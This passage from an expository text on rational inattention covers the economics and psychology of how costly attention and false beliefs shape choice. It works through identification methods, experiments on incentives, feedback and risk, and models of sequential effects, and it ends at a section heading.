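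Now suppose the analyst adds a bonus of 1 for each correct answer, and accuracy rises to 90 percent. The odds are now 9 to 1, so (b + 1)/λ = ln 9. Subtracting the earlier equation leaves 1/λ = ln 9 − ln 3 = ln 3. The unit cost λ is therefore 0.91, and the original payoff b is 1.0.

This calculation assumes that the person knows the states are equally likely, that the bonus is worth exactly 1 to them and does not change the cost of information, and that every error comes from incomplete information rather than from pressing the wrong button by accident. It also assumes that the cost is proportional to mutual information, and the answer depends heavily on this. Under that assumption, a small gain in accuracy costs twice as much at 90 percent as at 75 percent. If the cost were instead proportional to the square of mutual information, the same gain would cost 5.6 times as much at 90 percent.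 The same two accuracies would then imply that b + 1 = 5.6 × b, so the original payoff b would be 0.22.

A larger bonus would barely help distinguish the two costs. With a bonus of 2, the person would be right 96 percent of the time under the proportional cost and 95 percent under the squared one, and detecting that difference would take about a thousand choices. Charging the person 0.5 for each correct answer would work much better. Someone whose original payoff is 1.0 would still gain by being right, and would be right 63 percent of the time, while someone whose original payoff is 0.22 would lose by being right, and so would try to give the wrong answer. The charge at which a person stops trying to be right equals the original payoff, whatever form the attention cost takes. Finding that charge exactly takes a lot of work, though, because a person with almost nothing to gain attends little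 and answers almost at random.

### Testing for optimal attention without a cost formula

An analyst who already knows the payoffs can test whether a person's attention is optimal without assuming any particular cost. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, show how to do this with data on how often the person takes each action in each state. From these frequencies the analyst calculates how likely each state is when the person takes action a:

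γₐ(ω) = μ(ω) P(a | ω) / Σ μ(ω′) P(a | ω′)

Here μ is the prior, which the analyst also has to know, and the sum runs over all states ω′.

Caplin and Dean's condition on actions, "no improving action switches", requires the person to make good use of whatever they have learned. For every action a that the person takes and every available alternative b,

Σ γₐ(ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ γₐ(ω) u(b, ω)

where the sums run over states and u is the payoff. If the person could have earned more on average by taking b every time they took a, they failed to use their information properly.

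Their condition on attention, "no improving attention cycles", compares several decision problems. Let G(A, π) be the average payoff in problem A for someone who has information π and acts on it as well as possible. For any sequence of problems A₁, A₂ and so on, in which the last is followed by the first again,

Σ G(Aᵢ, πᵢ) ≥ Σ G(Aᵢ, πᵢ₊₁)

This means the person could not have earned more in total by using the information from each problem in a different one. The cost of information does not appear because its total would be the same either way.

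Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. One problem pays 10 for being right in the first state and 20 for being right in the second, and the person is right two thirds of the time in both. Another problem pays 10 for being right in either state, and the person is right three quarters of the time. The average payoffs are 10 and 7.5, or 17.5 in total. If the two accuracy rates were swapped, so that the person was more accurate in the problem with higher stakes, the total would be 17.92, so no cost of information can make the person's actual choices optimal.

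Caplin and Dean prove that whenever both conditions hold, some cost function makes the choices optimal. The test is therefore easy to pass. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) points out that it checks only relative optimality, by comparing the person's way of paying attention in each problem with the ways they used in the others. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) shows that in a task with two states, the condition on actions requires only that the person take each action at least as often in the state where it is right as in the state where it is wrong. If the two states are equally likely and the person is equally accurate in both, the condition on attention requires only that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. Someone who is 75 percent accurate at every reward therefore meets both conditions.

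The conditions also can't replace the cost formula in the bonus example. A rise in accuracy from 75 to 90 percent satisfies them for any positive original payoff, so the analyst can't infer from them alone how much the person cared. If the analyst knows that the original payoff was 1, however, the conditions do limit the cost. The person passed up 15 percentage points of accuracy when they were worth 0.15 without the bonus, but chose to gain them when they were worth 0.30 with it. The extra information must therefore have cost between 0.15 and 0.30. The proportional formula gives a cost of 0.22.

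### How people respond to rewards

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) ran four experiments in which people saw red and blue balls on a screen and chose an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have found the right answer every time, but people often didn't.

One experiment tested whether people choose how much attention to give a decision. For example, a person might choose between a sure $10 and a bet that pays $8 or $11 with equal chances. Finding out what the bet will pay would add at most 50 cents on average, so the person may take the $10 without checking. Suppose a second bet is then offered that pays $18 if the first pays $8, and nothing if the first pays $11. Checking is now worth up to $4.50 on average, and a person who checks will sometimes learn that the first bet pays $11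 and choose it. Adding the second bet can therefore make people more likely to choose the first. This cannot happen if choices are random only because tastes vary from moment to moment, or because people see the screen with a fixed amount of error. Dean and Neligh found that it did happen, which is strong evidence that people adjust their attention.

Another experiment varied the reward for correctly telling 49 red balls from 51, setting it at 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. As a group, participants satisfied both of Caplin and Dean's conditions, and 81 percent individually showed no significant violation of either. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the conditions are easy to satisfy in such a simple task and only clear violations are significant.

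The proportional cost formula makes a much more specific prediction, which fit the data poorly. Under the formula, someone who is right 70 percent of the time for 40 points should be right 53 percent of the time for 5 points and 88 percent of the time for 95. Most participants responded less strongly to rewards than this. If a bonus hardly changes a person's accuracy, the formula implies that the bonus was small compared with what they already stood to gain. An analyst who used the formula to infer values with the bonus method would therefore tend to overestimate how much people cared about being right.

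Dean and Neligh also found that people told 60 red balls from 50 more easily than 51 from 50. Under the proportional formula, accuracy should be the same whenever the payoffs are the same, however alike the screens look. A unit cost measured on one set of screens may therefore be wrong for another. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), concludes that the best-fitting cost allows a more flexible response to rewards and makes some states harder to tell apart than others. The unit costs also varied widely between people, so an average could be badly wrong for any one of them.

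In a further experiment, Dean and Neligh varied how likely each state was and told participants the odds. Most participants used this information well, which supports the assumption of a correct prior in the laboratory, but people usually aren't told the odds outside it.

### What one menu can't show

Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) prove in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* that an analyst who knows only a person's exact cost of information can predict almost nothing about what the person will choose from a single menu. Unless a pattern of choices would require information that is impossible to get, some set of payoffs makes that pattern, or one arbitrarily close to it, optimal. In the two-state example with a unit cost of 0.91, an accuracy of 60 percent is optimal for a payoff of 0.37, and 99 percent is optimal for a payoff of 4.18. This result complements Armstrong and Mindermann's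 proof that any values can fit a person's behavior if the planner is unknown, because it shows that almost any behavior can fit some values even when the planner is known.

Lipnowski and Ravid show that the proof doesn't rely on people being indifferent between their options. Nearly every pattern of choices is the only optimal one for some payoffs, as long as more information always costs more, there are at least as many states as actions, and the person can choose fairly freely what to learn.

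This result holds because, when the cost function is smooth, each pattern of choices corresponds to one set of payoffs, apart from amounts that are the same for every action and so don't affect the choice. The analyst can calculate those payoffs from choices in one menu and use them to predict choices from others. Lipnowski and Ravid show that choices from a large menu often determine the choices from every smaller menu within it.

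Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the person earns b for naming the right one. They are right 60 percent of the time and give each wrong answer 20 percent of the time. With proportional costs, b/λ is again ln 3. If the analyst removes the third answer, the person should be right 75 percent of the time in the first two states and choose each remaining answer half the time in the third. If they are instead right 90 percent of the time in the first two states, they can't have proportional costs with the same unit cost and payoffs in both menus.

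This prediction tests the form of the cost but not its size, since only the ratio of payoffs to unit cost affects the choices. Lipnowski and Ravid avoid this problem by assuming that the analyst knows the cost function. An analyst who doesn't know it needs something of known value, such as the bonus, to express the person's payoffs and costs in money.

### When the person's beliefs may be wrong

The bonus calculation assumed that the person knows the two states are equally likely. Suppose they wrongly think the first state has a probability of 0.6, and that b is 1 and λ is 0.91 as before. The first answer then has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The person is right 87.5 percent of the time in the first state and 56 percent in the second, or about 72 percent overall. The bonus of 1 raises overall accuracy to 89 percent. An analyst who looked only at these overall figures would estimate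 a unit cost of 0.86 and a payoff of 0.81.

The analyst can correct the mistake by looking at the states separately. The odds of a right answer are 7 to 1 in the first state and 9 to 7 in the second, so their product is 9. A person with correct beliefs has odds of 3 to 1 in each state, which give the same product. The products match because the false belief multiplies the odds in one state and divides them in the other by the same factor. The analyst can also use the difference between the states to work out the weights, and from them the belief.

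Kristensen and Zhu prove a general version of this result. They divide an option's payoff into a part that the person already knows, such as its price, and a part they have to learn about, such as its quality. If the analyst can observe everything that makes people differ, the unit cost is

λ = (v − v′) / (log odds at v − log odds at v′)

where v and v′ are two values of the part that the person has to learn about, and the log odds compare choosing that option with choosing a default. Because the prior affects only the weights, which cancel in the subtraction, the formula holds even if the prior is wrong. The analyst can therefore recover the unit cost, and how much people value each feature they have to learn about, without knowing what they believe. The analyst must still fix a unit of measurement, for instance by setting the effect of one feature to 1.

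The part that people already know is harder to recover. A lower price makes an option more attractive, but it also changes how worthwhile it is to learn about the option, which depends on what the person expects to find. The analyst can still recover this part if they know the person's prior, even if that prior is wrong. Otherwise, Kristensen and Zhu have to restrict the form of people's valuations, which lets them recover the prior as well.

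Much of this fails when people differ in ways the analyst can't observe. Suppose half of a group thinks the first state has a probability of 0.6 and the other half gives it 0.4. The group is right 72 percent of the time in both states, so looking at the states separately no longer shows that anyone has a false belief. The analyst would again estimate a cost of 0.86 and a payoff of 0.81, and couldn't detect the mistake from the group's answers. Averaging over different people causes a similar problem in Kristensen and Zhu's model, where people differ in their tastes and costs but not in their priors. Kristensen and Zhu can still recover how people value the features they have to learn about. They can recover the unit cost only if they already know part of how it varies, and the value of the features people already know only if the prior is partly known or not too far from the truth. They see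 little hope of recovering the prior itself.

Kristensen and Zhu also assume that the analyst knows which observed features affect the known payoff, which affect the payoff people have to learn about, and which affect the cost of learning. They call this a strong assumption. In the shop example, the sign and the neighbor's news each affected only one of the three, but a product label or a job advertisement could easily affect several.

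### Changing pay and the cost of attention separately

Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, recovers tastes and information costs using two observed features that are unrelated to people's hidden tastes. The first changes the payoff but not the cost of information, and the second changes the cost but not the payoff. The approach is semiparametric because it assumes that the cost is proportional to mutual information but does not specify the shape of the distribution of tastes or how the cost depends on the second feature.

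Wang applies it to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. The wage changes the payoff, and the clarity of the task description changes how hard it is for workers to judge whether a task suits them. If 20 percent of workers accept a task at one wage and 50 percent accept it at a higher one, the analyst can treat the additional 30 percent as workers whose lowest acceptable wage, which Wang calls a switch point, lies between the two. When judging a task takes no effort, each worker knows how well it suits them, so switch points vary as much as tastes do. When judging takes effort, workers know less about their own suitability and rely more on what is true of workers in general, so their switch points lie closer together around the same average.

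If V is the variance of the switch points and δ is the effect of the wage on the payoff, then

δ² × V + 2 × δ × λ × C = 1

The 1 is the variance of tastes, which sets the unit of measurement. C is the covariance between the switch points and the log odds of accepting at those wages, which the analyst can calculate from the acceptance rates. When λ is zero, V equals 1/δ². The analyst can therefore recover δ from descriptions that make the task almost effortless to judge, and λ for other descriptions from how far V falls below 1/δ². For example, if the wage is measured so that δ is 1, acceptance follows a logistic curve, and the variance is a quarter below its maximum, the unit cost is about 0.08 standard deviations of taste.

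Wang's method requires that some descriptions convey information at almost no attention cost and that workers have correct beliefs about how tastes are distributed. If those beliefs are wrong, a researcher using the method could mistake them for tastes or attention costs. Kristensen and Zhu try to avoid this problem.

Wang's data cover 137 job postings from 2017:

| What the description specifies | Postings | Estimated unit cost | 95 percent interval |
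|---|---|---|---|
| Both the task and the workload | 29 | 0.0033 | 0 to 8 |
| Only the task | 83 | 0.0164 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Only the workload | 9 | 0.0079 | 0 to 2.11 |
| Neither | 16 | 0.0134 | 0 to 8 |

The estimated cost of information is lowest where one would expect. But every interval includes zero, and the widest extend to more than two thousand times the lowest estimate, so the data don't establish that the costs differ. By the estimates, making information free would raise the share of workers who accept a task from 2.6 to 12.9 percent, but the interval for that change runs from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 14.9. When Wang replaced the flexible distribution of tastes with a standard one that other researchers have used, the estimated cost fell to zero for every kind of description.

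The comparison also depends on Wang's assumption that tastes vary equally widely in every group of similar tasks, although Wang allows the average payoff to differ between groups. If workers largely agree about how pleasant one kind of task is, their switch points will lie close together, and the method will classify the task as hard to judge.

### What exactly people find hard to learn

A clearer description helps only with some kinds of uncertainty. In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, Engh (2025) gives the example of someone choosing health insurance, who may not know what each plan covers or what care they will need. Better plan descriptions solve only the first problem. The standard model combines the attention costs of both kinds of learning. Engh separates them and suggests estimating their relative size from what happens when a new plan enters the market.

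Suppose the new plan doesn't change how likely people are to come across plan A relative to plan B. The analyst then compares the change in the odds of choosing A over B in the whole population with the change among people who need the same care. In the standard model, both odds change by the same factor. The smaller the change among people with the same needs relative to the whole population, the more of the difficulty lies in finding out what the plans offer. In Engh's model, people sometimes choose a plan that is worse than another in every respect because ruling it out completely would take too much effort. An analyst who assumed they understood the plans would have to conclude that they wanted to lose money.

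All of these methods assume that people choose their information optimally. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, drop this assumption. They allow people to have learned nothing, everything, or anything in between, for any reason, and assume only that people update their beliefs correctly and then choose what seems best. The analyst can then recover only a range of possible preferences. In simulations, a wrong assumption about what people knew led to estimates far from the true preferences. The range remained valid, though it was sometimes wide.

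Gualdani and Sinha applied their method to the British general election of 2017. Researchers usually assume that voters know everything relevant about the parties. Several conclusions about what voters wanted held under that assumption, and also under the assumption that voters knew only the parties' positions on a few popular issues. Those conclusions were no longer clear when Gualdani and Sinha left open what voters had learned. They also estimated that if every voter were fully informed, fewer people would abstain and the Conservative and Labour parties would both lose vote share. Some people who abstained may therefore have had a preference between the parties but not known enough to act on it.

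## Experiments that separate costly thinking from false beliefs

Experimenters can use a bonus to measure the cost of attention only if people's errors come from inattention. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to think again when the pay goes up. Their accuracy stays the same, so the bonus formula gives an infinite cost of attention, even though thinking might have taken them almost no effort. Experimenters have to change more than the pay to avoid this mistake.

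### Seven changes and what each can show

Most experimental changes affect more than one thing at once, unlike the sign and the neighbor's news in the shop example.

| Change | If thinking is costly | If a belief is false | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | More effort, fewer errors | Little change | Effort may not help people who lack the right method |
| More time | Fewer errors | Little change | People may not use the time |
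| A second task that loads memory | More errors | Little change | People may already be answering without thought |
| Doing the computation for people | Errors shrink | Errors remain | The result may also correct the belief |
| Stating the true facts | Little change | Errors shrink | People may distrust or misuse the facts |
| Repeated feedback | Errors remain if every case needs fresh thought | Errors fade | People may ignore the feedback, or use it instead of thinking |
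| Asking for beliefs | Correct beliefs, wrong choice | A wrong belief that fits the choice | The question may prompt new thinking |

A false belief may be about the facts, such as how common a disease is, or about the method, as when someone thinks they can ignore how common the disease is. Telling someone the facts doesn't help if they have the wrong method, because they will misuse the facts. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, describe incorrect mental models, which leave out or misrepresent something important and make people confident in a wrong answer.

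Evidence from time limits and memory load is mixed. In the anchoring studies by Röseler and colleagues, time limits made no difference, but people who had to remember eight letters adjusted less from their anchors. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) cites several studies that link memory load to how people value gambles. But the effect of memory load can be misleading, because a load may also worsen the answers of someone reasoning from a false belief, and it won't worsen the answers of someone who saves effort by not thinking at all.

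### Offering a month's income

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi either $1.30 or $130 for a right answer. The larger sum was slightly more than the median student's monthly income. Some of the problems were trick questions, such as what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5, not 10.) Others asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, given that only 1 percent of women her age have it. Still others asked which cards to turn over to check a rule, stated either abstractly or as a bar's minimum drinking age.

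| Question | Percent right for $1.30 | Change for $130, in percentage points | Extra time taken for $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38 | +9.9 | 35% |
| Medical and similar odds, as percentages | 11 | −2.7 | 47% |
| The same odds, as counts of people | 25 | +7.5 | 52% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19 | −4.8 | 30% |
| Card rule, about drinking age | 59 | +2.8 | 28% |

The students spent more time on every kind of question, so they clearly noticed the money. But only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. For the odds, which were in percentages, the data rule out an improvement of more than 4 points. Sixty-eight researchers and Harvard students had forecast that the larger bonus would improve performance by about a quarter.

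The students also estimated quantities such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the sun to Jupiter, after comparing each with an arbitrary number. Raising that number by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 with the small bonus and by 5.1 with the large one. Enke and colleagues say this rejects the resource-rational model of anchoring. In the earlier example of a guess that starts 10 units from the right answer, it was best to stop after 7 steps. If the penalty for errors is a hundred times as large, it is best to take 27, which removes nearly all the bias. With the large bonus, the students took only 24 percent more time and were just as biased. They earned the bonus only if they came within 2 units of the truth, so a small improvement might not have earned them anything. Even so, the model does not easily explain why such a large bonus failed to reduce the bias.

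Enke and colleagues suggest that the students did not improve because they lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which effort alone does not supply. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that thinking takes little effort, or that the students held false beliefs about any facts. An extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. That figure may understate the benefit of extra time, because people who find a question hard also tend to spend longer on it. The students were fairly confident in their answers to the questions about odds, rating their confidence at 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of those answers were wrong. Some may have stopped because they thought they were right, and others because they saw that more effort would not help. Telling them that they were wrong would have affected these two groups differently.

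### Stating the facts and giving feedback

Esponda and colleagues did tell people they were wrong. In their experiment, 15 of 100 projects are successes, and a test gives the right result for 80 percent of projects, whether successes or failures. If the test is positive, the chance of success is

0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 41 percent

Many people answer 80 percent, ignoring how few projects succeed, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. One group of 64 students received the projects' success rate and the test's accuracy, and another 64 received neither. Both groups then saw the test result and the true outcome of a randomly drawn project in each of 200 rounds. Other groups took part in variations of the experiment.

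| What participants received | Average answer after 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Facts and feedback | 54 |
| Feedback only | 46 |
| Facts, feedback and a message that their first answers were wrong | 43 |
| Facts and feedback, with the frequencies worked out | 44 |
| Feedback only, with the frequencies worked out | 41 |

Students who were told the true numbers ended up further from the right answer than students who never saw them. The difference came from the 56 percent of the first group who began by ignoring the base rate completely. The rest of that group ended up about as accurate as the students who never saw the numbers.

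The message removed most of the error, even though it told participants nothing about the right answer and did not make the feedback easier to process. People must have been able to learn from the feedback but seen too little reason to try, which is good evidence of a false belief about the method. However, working out the frequencies for people also removed most of the error, which suggests that the effort of keeping track of them mattered too.

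In another variation, participants could lock in their answers and stop responding to feedback, although this did not let them leave earlier. Within 20 rounds, half of the participants given the facts had locked in their answers, compared with 6 percent of those not given them. Some who locked in early may have been right to do so, because people who know how to use the facts need less feedback. But 39 percent of those who began by ignoring the base rate never changed their answer.

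Esponda and colleagues estimated how much of the problem was confidence and how much was inattention. In their model, a person's answer after n relevant rounds is

(η × first answer + σ × n × observed frequency) / (η + σ × n)

where η is the person's confidence in the first answer, measured in rounds of evidence, and σ is the share of the feedback they take in. For people with the facts, the estimates were 4.2 and 0.10. By the end, a typical participant had seen 59 positive tests. Someone who began at 80 percent would then answer 57 percent. With the attention of people who had not seen the facts, 0.18, they would answer 52 percent, and with full attention 44 percent.

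The answer depends only on the ratio of σ to η, so the same learning could come from half the confidence or twice the attention. Esponda and colleagues separated confidence from attention by assuming that people paid full attention when the frequencies were worked out for them. This may not be true of everyone, since 8 percent of the participants with the facts still ignored the base rate at the end. If some of them weren't looking at the frequencies, the model counts their inattention as confidence.

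A second task gives clearer evidence that confidence matters. A participant and a computer each vote for a safe option that pays $6 or a risky one that pays $10 or nothing. The risky option is chosen only if both vote for it, and the computer votes for it only when it will pay $10. Voting for the risky option therefore always pays $6 or $10, but many people see an ordinary gamble and vote for the safe option. After 99 rounds of feedback, 57 percent of people who had seen the numbers voted for the risky option, compared with 75 percent of those who had not. When Esponda and colleagues described the options in a more complicated way, people with the numbers were less confident at first, and 70 percent of them ended up voting for the risky option. If the effort of working out the problem had been the main obstacle, the complicated description should have led fewer people to vote for it.

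Errors can also persist despite feedback when people or animals understand the task. Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, trained two monkeys to pick items worth different amounts of juice from a set of five. A monkey received the total if it was 0.8 milliliters or less, and nothing if it was more. The monkeys did worse on sets where finding the best combination required more computation, and they took longer to make their first choice when their solution matched a more complex procedure. They did well from the start and improved very little when they saw the same sets again. They could learn from the juice what their choice was worth but not whether a better combination existed, so their remaining errors are not a sign of a false belief about the task.

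### The same errors without risk

People tend to pay too much for small chances of winning and too little for large ones. They pay more than $1 for a 1 percent chance of $100, according to the research blog Data Colada. Economists usually attribute this to people's attitudes to risk, which would make it a matter of values. Oprea tested that explanation by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes holding $25 and 10 holding nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100, which is $22.50 for certain.

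Any other valuation of that mirror is an error, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Yet the 184 participants in the main experiment undervalued and overvalued mirrors much as they did lotteries, and the pattern was about 97 percent as strong. They also appeared to weigh losses more heavily than gains with mirrors, even where they could not lose, and this effect was about 80 percent as strong as with lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also deviated more from the average payoff when valuing lotteries (a correlation of 0.68).

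Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from shortcuts that people use because lotteries and mirrors are difficult to value. Simplifying the arithmetic, by using 4 boxes instead of 100 and $20 instead of $25 in some questions, had little effect, so the difficulty does not seem to lie there. When Oprea used university students, trained them more intensively and paid them five times as much, the pattern became weaker for both mirrors and lotteries. Costly thinking predicts this, but because all three things changed at once, the experiment can't show that the higher pay was responsible.

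Mirrors rule out attitudes to risk as an explanation only if participants understand that mirrors carry no risk. A participant who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will treat the two alike because of a false belief about the task. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, found that the similarity was due to the 75 percent of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. Oprea replied that the correlation between valuations of mirrors and lotteries is about as strong among participants who made no such errors. That supports a shared cause, but the correlation can stay high even if careful participants make much smaller errors with mirrors than with lotteries.

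Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, looked for this confusion directly. Their participants chose, for example, between $14 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $30, or between $14 and "0.5 × $30", both for certain. The options were balanced so that someone who always took the higher average payoff would choose the simple amount, such as the $14, half the time. People chose it 76 percent of the time with risk and 64 percent without. In some versions, people first filled in a table showing what each option would pay. When the table was correct, 97 percent of riskless choices went to the larger amount, compared with 65 percent when it had errors.

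The table tests what people believe, but it also makes them do the computation before they choose and leaves the result on the screen, so it can't show whether the errors came from confusion or from the effort of multiplying. Another of their treatments made it more obvious that the riskless options carried no risk, without doing any of the computation. The resemblance between the two kinds of choice again shrank sharply, which points to confusion. But confusion doesn't explain all the remaining errors. A quarter of the wrong riskless choices came from people with correct tables, who tended to avoid the option that needed a calculation. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that these people did not trust their own arithmetic.

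Several studies that Oprea cites found that calculating a real lottery's average payoff for people has little effect on how they value the lottery. This could mean that they have a genuine attitude to risk or, as Oprea argues, that the difficult part is deciding how much the risk matters to them.

Asking people how confident they are does not settle the matter either. Oprea's participants showed a stronger pattern if they described their decisions as imprecise, which suggests that they knew they were using shortcuts. But in the experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, people chose the safe option 78 percent of the time when they were fairly confident and only 43 percent when they were not, so if low confidence marks an error, the error was taking the risk. When the researchers asked 600 other people to explain their low confidence, they often meant that the gamble might turn out badly, or that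 they liked both options about equally.

### Frictions and mental gaps

The economists Handel and Schwartzstein distinguish frictions from mental gaps as reasons why people fail to use helpful information. Esponda and colleagues explain frictions as the costs of acquiring and processing the information, and mental gaps as misjudgments of its value. Both can lead to the same behavior, but the benefit of changing that behavior depends on which one caused it.

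Suppose two employees could each save $300 by switching to another insurance plan. Comparing the plans would take the first employee $350 worth of effort, so it is sensible not to compare them. The second would need only $20 worth of effort, but wrongly expects to save at most $10. If the employer makes everyone compare the plans, the first employee loses $50 and the second gains $280. If the employer compares the plans once and moves everyone to the cheaper one, both gain $300.

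Bernheim and colleagues would call the first employee's choice improvable but not a mistake. A choice is improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the person's goals and could calculate perfectly would choose differently. An employer who makes one comparison for a thousand people can therefore help even those who have made the best use of their own time.

A third employee may have kept the old plan because its fuller protection is worth $400 to them. Moving this person would leave them $100 worse off. Bernheim and colleagues therefore worry more about wrongly classifying a choice as improvable than about missing an improvable one. The same concern applies to risk. Oprea argues that policymakers should not treat the distorted weighting of probabilities as something people want. If participants made errors with mirrors mainly because they misread the task, following that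 advice could lead policymakers to override a real dislike of risk.

### When a false belief discourages thinking

In many cases a friction and a mental gap occur together. Esponda and colleagues cite a study by Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein of Indonesian seaweed farmers, who kept choosing the wrong pod size despite substantial evidence about what worked better. The farmers did not examine their data in ways that would have shown that size mattered. A farmer who thinks size is irrelevant has no reason to study it, so he never learns that it matters. Rational inattention can't describe this farmer, because it assumes that people know what information is worth before they decide whether to get it.

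A higher price for seaweed would not help a farmer who expects to learn nothing, because the farmer would still expect no gain. More harvests would not help either. A summary of yields by pod size probably would, but it would both spare the farmer the analysis and correct the false belief, so its success would not show whether the effort of analysis or the belief had been the obstacle.

People can also be wrong about how much further thought would help. Four people might give the same wrong answer to a question that pays $1 for the right one. Ana knows that her quick answer is wrong, but she would pay $2 to avoid the effort of finding the right one. Ben would pay only 10 cents to avoid that effort, but he is sure he is already right. Carla is equally sure, and would pay $2 to avoid the effort. Dev doesn't know a better method and can't work one out.

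| Person | Question pays $100 | Told the answer is wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Ben | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Carla | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Dev | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Raising the stakes alone would not distinguish Ben, Carla and Dev from one another, and only telling people they were wrong would not distinguish Ana, Carla and Dev. Trying each change separately would still leave Carla looking like Dev. Enke and colleagues raised the stakes without telling students they were wrong, and Esponda and colleagues told people they were wrong without raising the stakes, so neither experiment could identify someone like Carla. Teaching the method to people who still fail when both changes are made together would show whether they are like Dev.

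Few people are as certain as Carla. Suppose she thought there was a 5 percent chance that she was wrong, and that thinking would then give her the right answer. Thinking about a $100 question would be worth $5 to her, so she would do it, just as Ana would. An experimenter could still tell them apart by trying several stakes, with and without the message. Ana would think whenever the question paid more than $2, with or without the message. Carla would think only above $40 without the message, but the message would lower that threshold to $2.

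## Why recent events sway predictions

When people predict a random sequence, recent outcomes influence them more than older ones, even if the odds never change and older outcomes are just as informative. Psychologists call this a sequential effect. Researchers have worked out in detail how it could result from a false belief or from an effort to save computation, so it is useful for comparing the two explanations.

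Sequential effects also appear in reaction times. In one experiment, six people pressed one button for a small circle and another for a large one, over 1,560 trials in random order. They were fastest when a circle continued a run, either of repetitions (large, large, large) or of alternations (large, small, large), and slowest when it broke one. The runs arose by chance, so they could not be used to predict the next circle.

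### A world whose odds may change

Yu and Cohen reanalyzed these reaction times in *Sequential effects* and argue that people behave as if the odds might change at any moment. Old outcomes may then predate the last change, so it makes sense to discount them. In their model, the chance that the next circle repeats the last one stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α, and otherwise takes a new random value. The person applies Bayes' rule correctly and errs only in assuming that the odds can change.

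If someone assumed fixed odds, their estimate would settle down as outcomes accumulated, so runs would affect them much less in the second half of the experiment than in the first. But the six people were just as sensitive to runs in the second half.

Yu and Cohen show that the full calculation is close to a much simpler rule:

next prediction ≈ (1 − α)/2 + (α/3) × latest outcome + (2α/3) × previous prediction

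The latest outcome is coded as 1 for a repetition and 0 for an alternation. Each prediction keeps a fixed share of the previous one, so an outcome's influence shrinks by the same factor on every trial. In people's responses, this factor was 0.57. The full model matched this most closely with an α of 0.77, which means a change about every four trials.

Foucault and colleagues report in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* that people adapt their learning to how their environment changes, so it seems odd that people would go on expecting such frequent changes for more than 1,500 trials when there are none. Yu and Cohen argue that randomness is hard to recognize because a random sequence looks much like one whose odds keep changing. One of their simulated learners needed on the order of 50,000 trials to work out that a sequence was completely random.

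That could explain why people don't learn the truth for themselves, but Yu and Cohen cite an earlier study in which people showed sequential effects even after being told that the order was random. Yu and Cohen suggest that people may not fully trust the experimenter. They also raise the possibility that the brain has no explicit belief about change, only a rate at which old outcomes lose their influence. If so, the supposed belief is hard to distinguish from a limit on memory.

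### A price for precise beliefs

In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024) derive the same fading influence of past events from resource-rational analysis. They assume that a precise belief about the odds takes more mental resources than a vague one, perhaps because it requires more neurons or more activity. Under this assumption, a person could know that the odds are fixed and still never settle on an estimate.

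Let p be the chance of outcome A, B(p) the belief about p that Bayes' rule gives after the latest outcome, and K(p) the belief the person actually keeps. K is the belief that minimizes

∫ K ln(K / B) dp + λ ∫ K ln K dp

The integral on the left measures how far K departs from the correct belief. The one on the right is larger for narrower, more precise beliefs, and the cost weight λ says how much precision costs. Writing w for 1/(1 + λ), the whole expression equals

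(1 + λ) ∫ K ln(K / Bʷ) dp

Apart from a constant, this measures how far K is from a belief proportional to Bʷ, so it is smallest when K equals that belief. The person therefore raises the correct belief to the power 1/(1 + λ) and rescales it so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since this power is less than 1, the resulting belief is flatter and less certain.

The flattening happens again after every outcome. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by p if the outcome was A and by 1 − p if it was B, and the person then raises the product to the power w. The latest outcome therefore counts as w of an observation, the one before it as w², the one before that as w³, and so on. This is exponential forgetting, although nobody put forgetting into the model. The weights add up to

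w + w² + w³ + … = w / (1 − w) = 1/λ

With a cost weight of 0.1, the total is 10. No matter how long the person watches, their belief is never more precise than if they had seen ten outcomes and remembered them perfectly. Each outcome loses half its weight after the person sees about seven more.

Suppose this person starts with no idea of the odds. After a long sequence, their estimate of the chance of A is (a + 1)/12, where a is the total weight of the past As. The estimate is 7.6 percentage points higher if the latest outcome is A instead of B. For someone who assumed fixed odds and had no precision cost, the difference after 200 outcomes would be half a percentage point. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* that the precision cost also makes people underestimate high probabilities on average. In this example, if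 the true chance of A is 0.7, the average estimate is 0.67.

### Why the two accounts nearly coincide

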